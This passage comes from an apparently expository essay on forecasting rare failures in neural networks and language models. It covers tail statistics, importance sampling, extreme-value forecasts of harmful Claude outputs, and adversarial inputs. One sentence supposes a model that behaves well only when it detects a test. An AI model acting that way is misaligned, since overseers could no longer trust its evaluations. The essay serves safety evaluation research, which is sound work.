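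Suppose that a model fails whenever some internal score is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean. For a Gaussian score, this happens once in a million uses. With k = 0.01, the first correction raises the rate by 19%, so a billion uses would produce about 1,190 failures instead of 1,000. With k = 0.06, the rate more than doubles. This is only an illustration. In a real language model, harmful answers may not depend on a single score crossing a threshold.

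Errors in the spread of the score matter even more. If one network's scores have a standard deviation 5% larger than the theory predicts, the same threshold is 4.53 standard deviations away and the failure rate triples. A 1.6% error raises the rate by a factor of about 1.4. A forecast can therefore be accurate for typical inputs but poor for rare failures.

Rigorous bounds on the distance from a Gaussian don't solve this, because a distance between whole distributions only weakly constrains the probability of very rare events. If the constant in Favaro, Hanin and colleagues' 1/n bound for random networks is 1, an event's probability at a width of 10,000 can differ from its Gaussian value by up to 100 in a million. An event with a Gaussian probability of one in a million could then have any probability from zero to 101 in a million. *Wide neural networks* (2023) proves a related result for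 training, where the distance between the output distribution and its infinite-width limit shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

### Rare outputs come from unusual kernels

Large deviations theory, the mathematics of very improbable events, treats the tail directly. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, apply it to wide Bayesian networks. Let y be the output for one input, divided by √n. Before any training, the probability of an unusual y falls roughly as exp(−n·I(y)), where

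I(y) = minimum over κ of [y²/(2κ) + J(κ)]

Here κ is the last hidden layer's kernel for that input, and J(κ) measures how improbable it is that random weights produce this kernel instead of the usual one. The Gaussian limit keeps κ at its usual value, so it can underestimate the probability of a rare output.

A linear network with one hidden layer of 100 units shows why. Its output can land five standard deviations from the mean if the draw of output weights is a five-standard-deviation event. It can also land there if the hidden signal's mean square is 21% above average, which is only about a 1.5-standard-deviation event, and the draw of output weights is a 4.55-standard-deviation event. This combination is more likely than the single five-standard-deviation event, and outputs beyond five standard deviations are about three times as common as the Gaussian limit predicts.

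Papagiannouli and colleagues checked the theory by sampling 10 million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256. As width increased, the measured tail probabilities approached the predicted ones. When they conditioned the network on a few training examples, the preferred kernel differed from that of the Gaussian limit even at the most likely output. But these networks had only one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs. The rare events were also unusual networks rather than unusual inputs to a given network.

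### Calculating the tail of one random network

Wu and colleagues estimate the quenched average from a network's weights without running any inputs through it. Their method uses cumulants to track the distribution of signals layer by layer. The first two orders give the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way, but non-linear units require a series approximation. Keeping cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ at fixed depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth as (L/n)ᴷ, where L/n is the same ratio that controls Roberts and Yaida's expansion.

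The cumulant method was tested on rare events in random networks of width 256, by estimating how often a unit in the fourth hidden layer would receive a signal above 3. It used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events rarer than one in 5,695, ordinary sampling was less accurate than guessing zero. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about two in a million.

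This is the best evidence that an expansion around a Gaussian can be useful for rare events, provided it starts from the actual weights. But the method still depends on the network being random, and its proved error bound is an average over random weights, so the bound doesn't cover an unlucky or deliberately chosen network. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks will require access to the training history, to separate the structure that training selected from the remaining randomness.

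### Rare tokens in small language models

For trained language models, researchers have so far relied on statistical estimates. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. They gave transformers with one, two and four layers random inputs of eight kinds, such as fragments of Python code or strings of Spanish words. The target tokens were the top choice for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton measured these rates with about 4.3 billion samples, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

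Importance sampling worked best. It samples inputs that produce the target token more often, then corrects for the oversampling. The other approach fitted a distribution to the model's activations or logits and calculated the probability in its tail. The simplest version fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one, and barely did better than guessing the same constant for every token. A better version split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined parts from different samples as if they were independent, turning n samples into n² artificial ones.

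An importance sampling method that treated each input token separately did better on the smaller models, while one that allowed for interactions between tokens did better on the larger models. A team that chose an estimator by testing it on a small model might therefore choose the wrong one for a large model.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited the benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and pointed out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method overestimated the probabilities, with the largest errors for the rarest tokens.

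Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, an event with probability one in a million can be split into six stages that each have a probability of 10%. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and generates new ones from them. To do this it must assume a distribution of activations, and replacing a heavy-tailed distribution with a Gaussian raised the error score about fivefold in tuning tests. The method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low because the assumed tail was wrong. They conclude that a developer who worries most about underestimating a risk may prefer the method that overestimates.

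All these experiments concern a single token and random inputs. Harmful behaviour usually involves a long answer or a series of actions.

### Forecasting from hundreds of queries to tens of thousands

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic behaviour in Claude models. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers that query. This probability can be above zero even if the query never produces the behaviour in testing, so they could still use it in their forecast.

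Let Q(m) be the elicitation probability that one query in m exceeds. Extreme-value statistics, the theory of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large m

−log Q(m) = C · m^(−k)

Jones and colleagues fit the curve −log₁₀ Q = Cn⁻ᵏ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, where one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q. As an invented example, suppose Q is 10⁻⁸ when n is 100 and 10⁻⁶ when n is 1,000. Then −log₁₀ Q has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and it falls by another quarter each time n grows tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 3 in 100,000 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 4 in 10,000 for the worst of 100,000.

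The forecasts were tested on up to 1,000 times as many queries as they were based on. For requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability in this setting, 72% were within a factor of ten.

They compared this method with a log-normal fit, which is closer to an average-case prediction because it uses the mean and spread of all the queries.

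| Measure | Fit to the ten highest | Log-normal fit to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst query: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold: average error, in powers of ten | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |

In the last row, the tail fit was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, while the log-normal fit was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000. This is strong evidence against inferring rare behaviour from typical behaviour. But the tail fit still makes some very large errors. If 72% of its worst-query forecasts were within one power of ten and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

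Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

These forecasts extrapolate across the number of uses of one model, not across model size. To extrapolate across both, the hypothetical team could estimate C and k at several sizes along its scaling path and test whether the estimates follow a trend. The team would need many queries at each size, because each fit uses only the ten highest values.

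### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. An adversary can break that assumption by searching for inputs that make the model fail. Those inputs may be unusual, and the evidence on hard examples suggests that small and large networks may differ most on unusual inputs.

A bound for ordinary inputs carries over only if no input becomes too much more common:

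new failure rate ≤ R · old failure rate

where R is the largest factor by which any input's probability increases. If the old rate is one in a billion and R is 1,000, the new rate is at most one in a million. But an adversary who finds one failing prompt can send it every time. If the old distribution chose 30 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, that prompt had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴¹, so R is about 10¹⁴¹ and the bound is useless.

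Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could still use probability estimates by choosing a distribution wide enough to include every input the model might receive, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action under it. This could in principle reveal a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that no accidental action by the model would qualify.

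An estimate of the failure rate that doesn't depend on finding failures would be especially useful. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs. Minimizing an estimated failure rate during training might reduce failures that a search would never find.

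### What a separation of scales would add

Supporters of renormalization have a more ambitious answer, which is to prove a separation of scales. Such a proof would limit the effect of neglected detail, however improbable that detail is. Greenspan and colleagues distinguish a probabilistic version, which they consider reasonably achievable, from their ideal version, which strictly bounds the effect of every neglected component. Only the strict version would fully guard against an adversary who looks for the worst case.

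Even a strict bound on the effect of neglected detail would have to be very tight to be useful for rare failures. If that detail can change the probability of failure by at most 0.001, a predicted rate of one in a million could still be about a thousand times too low. An adversary could also exploit the features that the description keeps, so the team would have to search for harmful inputs that use those features as well.

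Physicists can prove separation of scales in many idealised systems and support it with measurements in others. Greenspan and colleagues don't prove it for any neural network, even a toy one, and they accept that worst-case guarantees may be impossible in some regimes.
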